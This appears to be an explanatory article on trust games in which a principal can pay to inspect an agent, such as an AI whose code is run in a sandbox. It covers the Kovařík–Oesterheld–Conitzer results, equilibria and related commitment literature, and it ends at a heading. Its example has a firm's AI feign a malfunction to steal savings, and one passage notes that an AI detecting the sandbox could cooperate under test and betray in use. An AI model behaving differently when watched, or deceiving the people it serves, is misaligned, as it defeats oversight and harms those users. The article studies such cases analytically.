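# Trust games in which a principal can pay to inspect the agent first

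## What is the trust game, and what does inspection add to it?

A trust game, common in game theory and experimental economics, models a deal that one party can spoil. One player, the principal, decides whether to entrust something of hers to another player, the agent. If she does, the agent can honour the trust, which leaves both better off than with no deal, or betray it, which leaves the agent even better off but the principal worse off than with no deal. Kreps (1990) modelled dealings between a buyer and a seller this way in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. The game resembles a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, because only the agent can gain by cheating.

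In a more recent variant, the principal can pay to inspect the agent before she decides, and so learn what it is going to do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) set out the mathematics of this option, which they call simulation, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They had AI agents in mind, since someone who has a program's source code can run it in advance, but the mathematics does not require the agent to be a machine. They asked whether the option to inspect leads self-interested players to cooperate where they otherwise would not.

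### The game without inspection

Alice, the principal in their example, has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A firm called Bobble, the agent, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off everything, savings and profit together. Alice then loses her $100,000 and Bobble walks away with $150,000. If Alice turns the offer down, both get nothing. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

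| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the general case, G is the principal's gain from cooperation (25), L is her loss if the agent betrays her (100), R is the agent's reward for cooperating (25), and H is its gain from betrayal (150). All four are positive, and H is larger than R. The payoffs in the top row add up to 50 in either column, so trust creates $50,000 of new wealth whatever Bobble does, while walking out creates none.

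A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Against a Bobble that is sure to cooperate, Alice's best response is to trust (25 against 0). Against one that is sure to betray, it is to walk out (0 against −100). Bobble can also leave the matter to chance, for instance with a program that cooperates nine times in ten. Game theorists call a set of probabilities over actions a mixed strategy, and an action that a player takes for certain a pure one. If Bobble cooperates with probability q, trusting is worth

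25q − 100(1 − q) = 125q − 100

to Alice. This is above zero only if q is above 0.8, or L/(G + L) in letters. She stands to lose four times what she stands to gain, so she needs odds of better than four to one.

If Alice trusts with probability t, Bobble earns 25t on average by cooperating and 150t by betraying. Betraying is therefore better for Bobble whenever t is above zero. If t is zero, both choices earn it nothing.

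In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If Alice trusted with any positive probability, Bobble's only best response would be to always betray. But if Bobble always betrays, Alice's only best response is to always walk out, so no equilibrium can include any chance of trust. In every equilibrium, Alice walks out and both players get zero.

There are many such equilibria, because a firm that nobody deals with loses nothing by being honest. Walking out is a best response for Alice as long as q is no higher than 0.8, and the equilibria that Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer list range from q = 0, where Bobble is certain to betray, to q = 0.8. Above 0.8, Alice would want to trust Bobble, who would then want to betray her. They describe Bobble as betraying "with high probability", but a one-in-five chance of betrayal is enough to keep Alice away.

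The same reasoning helps find equilibria in which players do randomise. A player will mix two actions only if both have the same expected payoff; otherwise she would drop the worse one. This is the indifference principle, and it means that one player's payoffs determine the other's probabilities. Rasmusen (2005), who calls the technique the "payoff-equating method", remarks on how strange this looks in a game between a government and a pauper, where the government's payoffs determine that the pauper works 20 per cent of the time. The principle also shows why Alice can't trust only some of the time in equilibrium. She would mix trusting and walking out only if Bobble cooperated exactly 80 per cent of the time, which would require him to mix cooperating and betraying. But he would do that only if Alice never trusted.

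The two choices in the table are simultaneous. Bobble fixes its instructions without knowing whether Alice will accept, and Alice answers without knowing the instructions. Bohnet (2007) used a simultaneous trust game in experiments because many real cases look like this, such as an employer deciding whether to trust or monitor an employee before knowing how the employee will behave. The timing matters little in this small game. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that the game is strategically equivalent to one in which Alice moves first and the agent sees her choice. If she walks out, the agent's choice affects no one, so the agent may as well choose as though she had trusted.

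Alice's game is a simpler relative of the best-known trust experiment, the investment game in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Both players in that experiment start with $10. The first mover sends any part of hers to an anonymous partner, the experimenters triple it, and the partner returns any amount he likes. Alice, by contrast, must hand over everything or nothing, and Bobble either honours the deal or keeps everything. In theory, selfish players send nothing in either game because they expect nothing back. In the experiment, however, 30 of 32 first movers sent some money, according to EconPort's handbook summary, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. The Nash analysis of Alice and Bobble therefore describes how players would act if they cared only about their own payoffs, but it is a poor predictor of how students treat each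 other with ten dollars at stake.

### What a binding commitment would change

Alice would accept the deal if she had reason to believe that Bobble would cooperate. The standard model of such a reason is the Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and then chooses. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment before moving.

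His example shows why each requirement is needed. The leader can play Up or Down. Up gives her more whatever the follower does, so without commitment she plays Up, he replies accordingly, and each gets 1. If she can commit to Down and the follower can see that she has, his best reply changes, and she gets 2 while he still gets 1. If she only announced Down, he would ignore her, because he can work out that once he changed his reply she could go back to Up and get 3.

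Bobble is in the same position. A promise to cooperate gives Alice no reason to trust Bobble, because once she does, it gains another $125,000 by breaking the promise. If Bobble could visibly and permanently commit itself before Alice decides, it would commit to cooperation. She would walk out if it committed to betrayal, leaving it with nothing, but would trust it if it committed to cooperation, and each of them would get $25,000. Bobble is therefore better off giving up the chance of $150,000. Alice gains too, so the change is a Pareto improvement, meaning here that both players are better off.

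Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this property into a definition. A generalised trust game is any game in which the agent's best visible commitment to a single action leaves both players better off than every Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. In such games the two sides have a good deal available, and what stands in the way is that the principal cannot rely on the agent. (A leader might also commit to odds, say cooperation nine times in ten, which changes what it can gain.)

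### Inspection as a third action for Alice

Suppose that Bobble has no way to bind itself in plain view. In the story it does the next best thing and shares part of the AI's source code with Alice. For $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and find out whether it will cooperate. The moves now come in this order:

1. Bobble instructs the AI to cooperate or to betray, possibly at random.
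2. Alice, who has not seen the instruction, decides whether to pay the inspection price, c.
3. If she pays, she learns what the AI will do and then trusts it or walks out. If she does not pay, she must either trust blindly or walk out.
4. If Alice has trusted the AI, it carries out its instruction.

Alice could respond to an inspection in several ways, but the only sensible one is to trust the AI if it is going to cooperate and walk out if it is not. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore represent inspection as one extra row in the original table.

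| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out without inspecting | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice inspects, then trusts only if the AI will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In symbols, the new row is (G − c, R) and (−c, 0). In each column, Alice gets the payoff from her best reply minus the price of inspection, c, which she pays whatever the inspection shows. Bobble gets its own payoff from that same reply.

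Compared with blind trust, inspection costs Alice 7 if Bobble was going to cooperate anyway and saves her 93 if it was not. The effect on Bobble matters more. Inspection, in the last row, is the only choice by Alice that makes Bobble strictly better off cooperating, since it gets 25 rather than nothing. Bobble prefers to betray if Alice trusts blindly and is indifferent if she walks out.

It is not an equilibrium for Alice always to inspect and Bobble always to cooperate, for payoffs of 18 and 25. If Bobble were certain to cooperate, Alice would waste $7,000 by inspecting and would do better to trust blindly. But if Bobble expected blind trust, it would go back to betrayal. Any equilibrium with cooperation must therefore be a mixture in which Alice inspects only some of the time, and the indifference principle can show whether such a mixture exists.

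Alice's freedom not to look also separates this game from the Stackelberg model, in which the follower always sees the commitment for free. Alice sees Bobble's choice only if she pays a fee, and Bobble never finds out whether she did. The same freedom distinguishes the game from some well-known puzzles in decision theory. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as a variant of the trust game with inspection, but they note that the literature usually treats the behaviour of the predictor, here the driver, as fixed. Alice is a player with her own interests, including saving the fee.

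### What the model assumes

The new row is correct only if the code that Alice inspects is the code that will later handle her money, and if the AI either cannot learn whether it is in the sandbox or cannot react to knowing. Kovařík and colleagues mention that Bobble could break the first condition by handing over fake source code or by changing the code after sharing it. The second condition matters because, if the AI could both detect the sandbox and react to it, Bobble could deploy a program that cooperates under test and betrays in use, and Alice's $7,000 would buy her nothing. Together, the two conditions already provide much of the commitment in the Stackelberg model, because they prevent Bobble from changing its choice after Alice has looked.

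In the 2023 model, inspection tells Alice exactly what the AI will do, even if the AI decides by a random draw. Such action-revealing inspection ("pure-strategy simulation" in the literature) is hard to achieve when a program can use a source of randomness that nobody outside can predict. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues therefore also studied odds-revealing inspection ("mixed-strategy simulation"), which shows only the probability of each action, and they reached quite different results.

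Finally, the formula assumes that Alice chooses her best response to whatever she sees. This rules out threats that she would not want to carry out. For example, she might want to announce that she will walk out on any program that is less than fully honest. But if she then found one that cooperates nine times in ten, trusting it would still be worth $12,500 to her on average, so she would trust it. The assumption is mild in the table above, because inspection shows a definite action and her better reply is always clear. Kovařík and colleagues concede that in general it limits how far their results apply.

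The price of inspection is fixed, and neither player controls it. In practice the agent would probably have some influence over it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues observe that a firm that wants to win trust could make its program easier to understand or subsidise the inspection, and that a hostile firm could obscure its program's design.

### How this differs from program equilibrium

The idea of players reading each other's code predates the inspection game. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action on its player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

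His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, which leaves the deviator with at most the payoff of mutual defection, so neither has a reason to deviate. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. But in Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld noted that a single extra space in one of the two programs would break the construction. A lot of later work has gone into programs that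 respond to what the other program does instead of its exact text.

The inspection game differs from this setting in two ways. First, Alice can examine Bobble's AI, but the AI cannot examine Alice and make its behaviour depend on what it finds. This avoids the difficulty of two programs that each try to simulate the other. Second, Alice must pay $7,000 to inspect the AI, so Bobble can gamble that she won't. Tennenholtz's programs compare texts every time for free, so a player who deviates is certain to be punished.

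## Does costly inspection make cooperation an equilibrium?

It does, but Bobble still betrays Alice some of the time, and equilibria in which she walks out survive alongside the new one. With inspection at $7,000, Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which Bobble cooperates 93 per cent of the time, Alice inspects five times in six, and both earn more than zero on average. This result depends on action-revealing inspection. (If Alice could see only the odds, the equilibrium would disappear.)

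### Why Alice doesn't inspect every time

If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for Bobble to betray and Alice to walk out without inspecting, which produces nothing for either of them. Constant inspection and constant honesty can't last, because Alice would save the fee by trusting blindly and Bobble would then betray her. If Alice trusts blindly and Bobble betrays her, she would rather have walked out. If she walks out on an AI that was going to cooperate, she would rather have trusted it. If she inspects an AI that is certain to betray her, she pays $7,000 and learns nothing new. Cooperation therefore requires both players to randomize between actions.

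### The inspection equilibrium, step by step

The indifference principle gives the probabilities. Alice will mix blind trust with inspection only if both have the same expected payoff, and this depends on how often Bobble betrays. Let d be the probability of betrayal. In thousands of dollars, Alice's three options are worth:

- blind trust: 25(1 − d) − 100d
- inspection: 25(1 − d) − 7
- walking out: 0

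The first two lines share the term 25(1 − d), because Alice gets her profit either way if the AI cooperates. They differ only in that blind trust costs her 100d in expected losses, while inspection costs her 7 for certain. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble must betray 7 per cent of the time. Inspection then works like insurance at a fair premium, because Alice pays $7,000 to avoid a 7 per cent chance of losing $100,000. Both options are worth 16.25 to her, so she has no reason to walk out.

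Alice's probabilities must make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and betraying. Let t be the probability that she trusts blindly and 1 − t the probability that she inspects. If Bobble cooperates, it earns 25 in both cases. If it betrays, it earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she inspects, for an average of 150t. The two are equal when t = 25/150, so Alice must trust blindly one time in six and inspect the other five.

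The two mixtures combine into four possible outcomes:

| | Probability | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice inspects and finds that the AI will cooperate | 77.5% | 18 | 25 |
| Alice trusts blindly and the AI cooperates | 15.5% | 25 | 25 |
| Alice inspects and finds that the AI will betray her | 5.8% | −7 | 0 |
| Alice trusts blindly and the AI betrays her | 1.2% | −100 | 150 |
| Average | | 16.25 | 25 |

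Both averages are above the zero that Alice and Bobble get without inspection, so the new equilibrium is a Pareto improvement. Alice does worse than the $18,000 she would get if she always inspected and Bobble always cooperated, while Bobble does exactly as well. Alice loses all her savings about once in 86 games.

The two averages add up to 41.25, which is 8.75 less than the 50 a deal creates. Inspection fees account for about 5.8 of the difference. The other 2.9 is profit lost when Alice inspects, finds a dishonest AI and refuses the deal. Successful thefts don't reduce the total because they only move money from Alice to Bobble.

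Bobble earns 25 on average whatever it does, but 7 per cent is the only rate of betrayal consistent with Alice sometimes inspecting and sometimes trusting blindly. If Bobble betrayed her more often (but not so often that she gave up on the deal), Alice would inspect every time, and Bobble would do better to be honest. If it betrayed her less often, she would always trust blindly, and Bobble would do better to betray her every time. Neither player has to choose at random, however. Bobble's calculation is the same if it faces many possible clients, one in six of whom never checks, and cannot tell them apart.

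### How expensive inspection can be

Alice prefers inspection to blind trust if d, the probability of betrayal, is above 7 per cent. She prefers it to walking out if 25(1 − d) − 7 is above zero, which means that d is below 72 per cent. Her best response is therefore to trust blindly when d is below 7 per cent, to inspect when it is between 7 and 72 per cent, and to walk out when it is higher.

A higher price narrows this range from both ends. At a price of c thousand dollars, the lower end is c/100 and the upper end is 1 − c/25. At $15,000, for example, Alice would inspect only if the probability of betrayal were between 15 and 40 per cent. The two ends meet at 20 per cent when the price reaches $20,000. Above that price, inspection is never her best response, and the game has the same equilibria as it does without inspection. Kovařík and colleagues list the equilibria for every price, and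 their list changes at exactly $20,000.

Another way to see why Alice would never pay more than $20,000 to inspect Bobble is to compare inspection with a lottery in which she trusts blindly one time in five and walks out otherwise. On average, the lottery would earn her $5,000 if Bobble is honest and lose her $20,000 if Bobble is dishonest. An inspection costing $21,000 would leave her with a gain of $4,000 if Bobble is honest and a loss of $21,000 if Bobble is dishonest. The lottery is better in both cases, so Alice would reject the inspection whatever she believes about Bobble.

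Kovařík and colleagues also state that, in any game, a principal will never inspect if the price exceeds the difference between her highest possible payoff and the payoff she can guarantee herself. For Alice, that difference is 25 − 0 = 25, so this limit is correct but higher than it needs to be.

### Why walking out remains an equilibrium

If Alice is sure that Bobble will betray her, she has no reason to spend $7,000 to confirm it, so she walks out without inspecting. And if she neither trusts nor inspects, Bobble gains nothing by writing an honest program, because she will never find out. Their choices are best responses to each other and so form an equilibrium, as in the game without inspection.

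Walking out is Alice's best response as long as the probability that Bobble betrays her is at least 72 per cent. Without inspection, the threshold was only 20 per cent. Inspection therefore eliminates the walk-out equilibria in which the probability of betrayal is at least 20 but below 72 per cent. If Bobble betrayed half the time, for instance, Alice could inspect it and make 12.5 − 7 = 5.5 on average, where before she could do no better than zero. But losing these equilibria doesn't directly help either player, since every walk-out equilibrium gives both of them zero, and the ones with betrayal at 72 per cent or more are still there.

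Alice can't mix only inspection and walking out in equilibrium. She would be indifferent between the two only if Bobble betrayed exactly 72 per cent of the time. But if she never trusted blindly, betrayal would earn Bobble nothing, while honesty would earn it 25 whenever she inspected. Bobble would therefore always cooperate, and Alice would no longer be indifferent. At $7,000, the game thus has exactly one equilibrium with inspection, plus the whole range of walk-out equilibria. The Nash concept alone doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

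### The same results in letters

Kovařík and colleagues give these results in Alice's dollar amounts. The formulas below, in G, L, R and H, are not in their paper but are derived here by the same steps. The last column applies them to the example in their follow-up paper, in which Alice lends $100,000 to a robot. The robot can either make a $40,000 profit and split it with her or steal the $100,000. Analysing the robot costs $2,000.

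| | Formula | Bobble's AI | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent betrays | c/L | 7% | 2% |
| Probability that the principal trusts blindly | R/H | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Probability that she inspects | 1 − R/H | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| Principal's average payoff | G − c − cG/L | 16.25 | 17.6 |
| Agent's average payoff | R | 25 | 20 |
| Price ceiling | GL/(G + L) | 20 | 16.7 |
| Least betrayal in a walk-out equilibrium | 1 − c/G | 72% | 90% |

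The first five rows describe the inspection equilibrium and hold for any positive price below the ceiling. Within that range, the principal's average payoff is positive, so the equilibrium is a Pareto improvement over walking out. At the ceiling, her payoff falls to zero.

In the inspection equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs, so increasing the amount Bobble can steal changes only how often Alice inspects. If he could steal $300,000 instead of $150,000, Alice would inspect eleven times in twelve, and Bobble would still betray 7 per cent of the time and still earn $25,000.

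If a guarantee scheme covered half of Alice's loss, a theft would cost her $50,000. Inspection would then be worth less to her, and Bobble would have to betray 14 per cent of the time to keep her willing to pay for it. Her average payoff would fall from 16.25 to 14.5, so the guarantee would leave her worse off in this equilibrium.

The price ceiling is always below both G and L, so it stays below G however large the possible loss becomes. If Alice stood to lose $10 million for the same profit of $25,000, the most she would pay for an inspection would still be slightly less than $25,000. She can protect her savings for free by walking out. The inspection only adds a safe way to collect the profit, so it can't be worth more than the profit.

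### What the inspection is worth to Alice

Kovařík and colleagues extend this reasoning to other games by means of the value of information. This is the difference between two averages. The first is what the principal would earn if she learned the agent's action for free each time and then responded to it. The second is the most she can earn if she knows only the agent's probabilities. For a game in which the agent plays action b with probability p(b), they define it as

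value of information = Σ p(b) · (her best payoff against b) − (her best payoff against the mixture p)

For Alice, the first term is 25(1 − d), since she would take every honest deal and refuse every dishonest one. The second term is her expected payoff from either trusting without inspecting or walking out, whichever is higher.

| Probability of betrayal | Alice's best payoff without the information | Her payoff with free information | Value of information |
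|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 (trust) | 25 | 0 |
| 7% | 16.25 (trust) | 23.25 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 (either) | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 (walk out) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 72% | 0 (walk out) | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 (walk out) | 0 | 0 |

The information is worth nothing to Alice when Bobble is certain to cooperate or certain not to. It is worth most at 20 per cent, where trusting and walking out are equally good for her. Its value there is 20, so she will never pay more than 20 for an inspection.

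The principal's payoff from inspecting equals her best payoff without inspecting, plus the value of information, minus the price. She therefore never inspects if the value is below the price and always inspects if it is above. She can mix inspection with another action only if the value equals the price, which is the first part of Lemma 10. In the table, the value of information equals the $7,000 price at 7 per cent and 72 per cent. At 7 per cent, the alternative to inspection is blind trust, which gives the inspection equilibrium. At 72 per cent, the alternative is walking out, which gives the mixture that collapsed.

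It follows that Alice makes no net gain from what she learns. Inspection screens out some bad programs, but on average this saves her exactly what she pays the programmer. Given how Bobble behaves, she would earn the same $16,250 if she never inspected. She is better off than in the original game only because Bobble is now honest 93 per cent of the time, and it is honest because she might inspect.

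Kovařík and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the original game remains one after inspection becomes available if and only if the price of inspection is at least as high as the value of information in that equilibrium. If the agent's action in the equilibrium is certain, that value is zero, so the equilibrium survives at any price that isn't negative. This is true of the equilibrium in which Bobble always betrays, so it would disappear only if Alice received a subsidy for inspecting.

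### From Alice's game to all generalised trust games

Other generalised trust games can have many actions for each player and payoffs unlike Alice's, but in all of them, as in Alice's, both players would gain if the agent could visibly commit itself. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in nearly all such games, if inspection is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the principal inspects with positive probability and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game (Theorem 5 in the full version of the paper, Theorem 4 in the conference version).

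"Nearly all" refers to the theorem's condition on ties. If the principal has several equally good replies to one of the agent's actions, the agent must be indifferent among them too. Alice's game meets this condition because she has a single best reply to each of Bobble's actions. Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range meet it with probability one, since exact ties almost never occur.

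The proof builds the new equilibrium from a baseline and a deviation. The baseline is what would happen if the agent could commit to an action. The agent would choose the best action to commit to, and the principal would give her best reply. In Alice's game, Bobble cooperates and she trusts it. The deviation is an action that tempts the agent away from the baseline, here betrayal. The argument below covers the case where the agent has only one best commitment.

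1. The baseline can't be an equilibrium of the original game. By definition, it is better for both players than every equilibrium, and it can't be better than itself.
2. In the baseline, the principal is already giving her best reply. The agent must therefore be the one who could gain by switching, so a tempting deviation exists.
3. The deviation must pay the agent less than the baseline if the principal inspects. Otherwise it would have been at least as good an action to commit to.
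4. The agent thus gains from the deviation if the principal doesn't inspect and loses if she does. With the right probability of inspection, it is indifferent.
5. The principal wastes the fee if the agent sticks to the baseline, but inspection spares her a loss if the agent deviates. If the fee is smaller than that loss, the right probability of deviation makes her indifferent as well.

The last step needs the condition about ties. Suppose the principal's baseline reply were also a best reply to the deviation, so that inspection would save her nothing. Under the condition, the agent would then earn the same from the deviation whether the principal inspected or not, which contradicts steps 2 and 3. Without it, the contradiction would not follow, because the agent's payoff could still depend on which best reply the principal chose.

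In the resulting equilibrium, the agent deviates with a probability proportional to the price of inspection. When the price is low, the agent rarely deviates, and the principal earns almost as much as she would in the baseline. The baseline is better than every old equilibrium by a fixed margin, so the new equilibrium is also better than all of them if the price is low enough. The theorem doesn't specify a general threshold, but in Alice's game any price under $20,000 is low enough. The agent bears none of the cost. It is indifferent between the baseline and the deviation, so its average payoff is exactly what it would earn by committing itself, which is why Bobble gets the full $25,000.

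An agent may have several tempting deviations. Kovařík and colleagues rank them by an attractiveness ratio, which is the agent's gain if the principal doesn't inspect divided by its loss if she does. The principal has to inspect often enough to deter the most attractive deviation, and that rate also deters the others. For Bobble's theft the ratio is (150 − 25)/(25 − 0) = 5, so Alice inspects five times for every time she trusts blindly. Suppose Bobble could also write a program that skims, leaving Alice with a loss of 10 and Bobble with 60. The ratio for skimming is only 35/25 = 1.4. At Alice's current rate of inspection, skimming would earn Bobble 60/6 = 10 on average, much less than the 25 Bobble earns by being honest.

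Sometimes the players have to mix several deviations or several baseline replies. The proof finds the right mixture using an auxiliary game. The agent chooses a deviation and receives its attractiveness ratio as a payoff, while the principal chooses a baseline reply to minimise how much she would regret not having inspected. This game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium, which gives the missing probabilities.

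The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. In the follow-up paper, Kovařík and colleagues point out that inspection can introduce new equilibria that are good and others that are worse than some or all of the old ones. The theorem also applies only to generalised trust games. For games in general, they prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether inspection adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every old one, so no method is likely to answer the question quickly for every large game.

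The proof also covers a case in which the principal inspects every time, which happens when the agent has several equally good commitments and no single reply is best against all of them. Kovařík and colleagues sketch a variant of Alice's game in which the AI can cooperate in two incompatible ways. If Alice prepares for the right one, both players get 25; if she prepares for the wrong one, both lose 999. Suppose that betrayal pays what it did before and that Bobble chooses each way of cooperating half the time. Alice now knows that the AI is honest, but if she skips the inspection and guesses which way to prepare, she will lose 487 on average. Her best alternative to inspecting is to walk out with nothing. She therefore pays the $7,000 every time, Bobble never betrays her, and they earn the 18 and 25 that they couldn't sustain in the simpler game.

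This arrangement works only if Bobble earns exactly the same from both ways of cooperating. If one paid slightly more, Bobble would choose that one whenever it expected an inspection. Alice would then know which way to trust and could again save the fee. Accordingly, Kovařík and colleagues show that when payoffs are drawn at random and inspection is cheap, no equilibrium has the principal inspecting every time.

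## Does even a small observation cost destroy the value of commitment?

Even a small observation cost destroys the value of commitment in many games that economists study, but not in Alice's. Since the 1990s, economists have analysed games in which a leader commits to an action and a follower sees it imperfectly or must pay to see it. Their best-known finding is that even a tiny obstacle of this kind can leave the leader with no benefit from committing. Here, Bobble is the leader and Alice is the follower. The finding does not rule out the inspection equilibrium, in which Bobble earns as much as if it had committed itself in plain view. That equilibrium is mixed, and the finding covers mixed equilibria only in certain games, mainly those in which the leader chooses from a continuous range, such as how much to produce.

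### Bagwell's example

The debate began with noisy observation. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, separated two assumptions that models of commitment usually make together: that one player moves first, and that the other sees the move perfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. Each player chooses S or C, for Stackelberg and Cournot (in Cournot's model, competing firms choose their output simultaneously). With the leader's payoff first:

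| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets one more from C than from S whatever the follower does, much as Bobble gets more from betrayal whenever Alice trusts it. The follower does best by matching the leader. If they choose simultaneously, both play C and each gets 4. If she sees his choice first, he can play S, she will match it, and he gets 5. The value of commitment is the leader's gain from moving first and being observed, here 5 − 4 = 1. This commitment lowers the follower's payoff from 4 to 2, whereas in Alice's game a visible commitment by the agent benefits both sides.

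Suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the leader were certain to play S, a signal of C could only be an error, so the follower would ignore it and play S. He could then get 6 by switching to C, so there is no equilibrium in which he always plays S. If he is certain to play C, she again ignores the signal and plays C, which makes C his best choice. This is the only pure equilibrium, and it gives each player 4, as if the follower had seen nothing.

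The argument holds even if the signal is right 99.99 per cent of the time. It requires only that either signal can follow either choice, so that no signal proves that the leader has deviated.

Kim objects in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* that this requires implausible beliefs. Suppose a worker's output matches his effort with probability 0.9999 and falls one unit short with probability 0.0001. An employer expects an effort of ten and sees an output of nine. Under the standard rules, she must still believe that the worker put in ten and was unlucky, although it seems far more natural to conclude that he put in nine. Kim's alternative lets her suspect a deviation whenever the signal would be unlikely enough without one, and under a mild condition this restores the leader's advantage.

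### The reply from mixed strategies

Bagwell's conclusion also depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) proved in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for a very similar game, and the formulas fit Bagwell's payoffs too. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after a signal of S. After a signal of C, she plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). A second mixed equilibrium has the leader playing S with a probability of only ε. At 1 per cent noise, the three equilibria work out as follows:

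| | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal S | Follower plays S after signal C | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed, low commitment | 1% | 51% | 0% | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Mixed, high commitment | 99% | 100% | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader plays C 1 per cent of the time, which gives the follower a reason to take the signal seriously. When she sees a signal of C, it is equally likely that he played C and the signal was right or that he played S and the signal was wrong. She is therefore indifferent between C and S, and she plays C about half the time, which is just enough to stop the leader from playing C more often.

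The high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time. The follower's probability in the formula reaches zero at ε = 1/4, and Turocy's calculations give the same threshold.

Bagwell worked out the mixed equilibria of his example but emphasized the pure one. According to Huck and Müller, van Damme and Hurkens replied that nobody had justified this preference. Van Damme and Hurkens also developed a theory of how rational players choose among several equilibria, and it selects the one with high commitment.

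Their result extends beyond one leader and one follower. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation remains approximately an equilibrium outcome under slight noise. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, studied a model in which leaders must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, and found that no mixed equilibrium with imperfect observation comes close to the outcome with perfect observation.

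### When the follower must pay to look

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, replaced the noise with a fee. A follower who pays sees the leader's choice perfectly, and one who doesn't pay sees nothing, which is the same decision that Alice faces. Várdy showed that commitment has no value in any pure equilibrium, however small the fee. The reasoning is short:

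1. In a pure equilibrium, the leader plays one action for certain, and the follower correctly expects it.
2. Looking would only confirm what she already expects, so she won't pay even a cent for it.
3. Since she doesn't look, the leader's choice can't influence hers. He picks whatever is best for him given what she is going to do, just as he would if they moved simultaneously.

Kim's remedy does not help here, because a follower who never looks never gets a surprising signal.

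Várdy's result for mixed equilibria is much more favourable to the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, report that his game also has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment in full if the fee is low enough. (They add that in a later laboratory experiment by Morgan and Várdy, leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive.)

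Bagwell's payoffs can illustrate how such an equilibrium works. Suppose that the follower can see the leader's choice for a fee of 0.1. The leader plays S nine times in ten. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking helps her only if the leader has played C, because she then earns 4 instead of 3. He plays C one time in ten, so looking gains her 0.1 on average, which equals the fee. If the leader plays S, he gets 5 whether she looks or not. If he plays C, he gets 6 when she doesn't look and 4 when she does, for an average of 5. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the leader earns the same 5 as he would if the follower could see his commitment for free.

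This equilibrium has the same structure as the inspection equilibrium in Alice's game. Here, however, the follower gets 2.1, less than the 4 she would get in the pure equilibrium.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute the loss of value in pure equilibria to the follower's ability to choose whether to look. In their example, the leader gets 6 if the players move simultaneously and 7 if he commits and the follower is certain to see his choice. They then let a random draw determine whether she sees it, at no cost and whether she wants to or not. If she sees it with a probability of at least 3/4, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the leader commits and gets 7. If the probability is 2/3 or less, he gets only 6, and in between he has to mix. The follower learns nothing new in the equilibrium with commitment either, since she already knows what the leader will do. But she can't choose not to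 look, so he has to consider how she would respond if he deviated.

### Why mixing fails in smooth games

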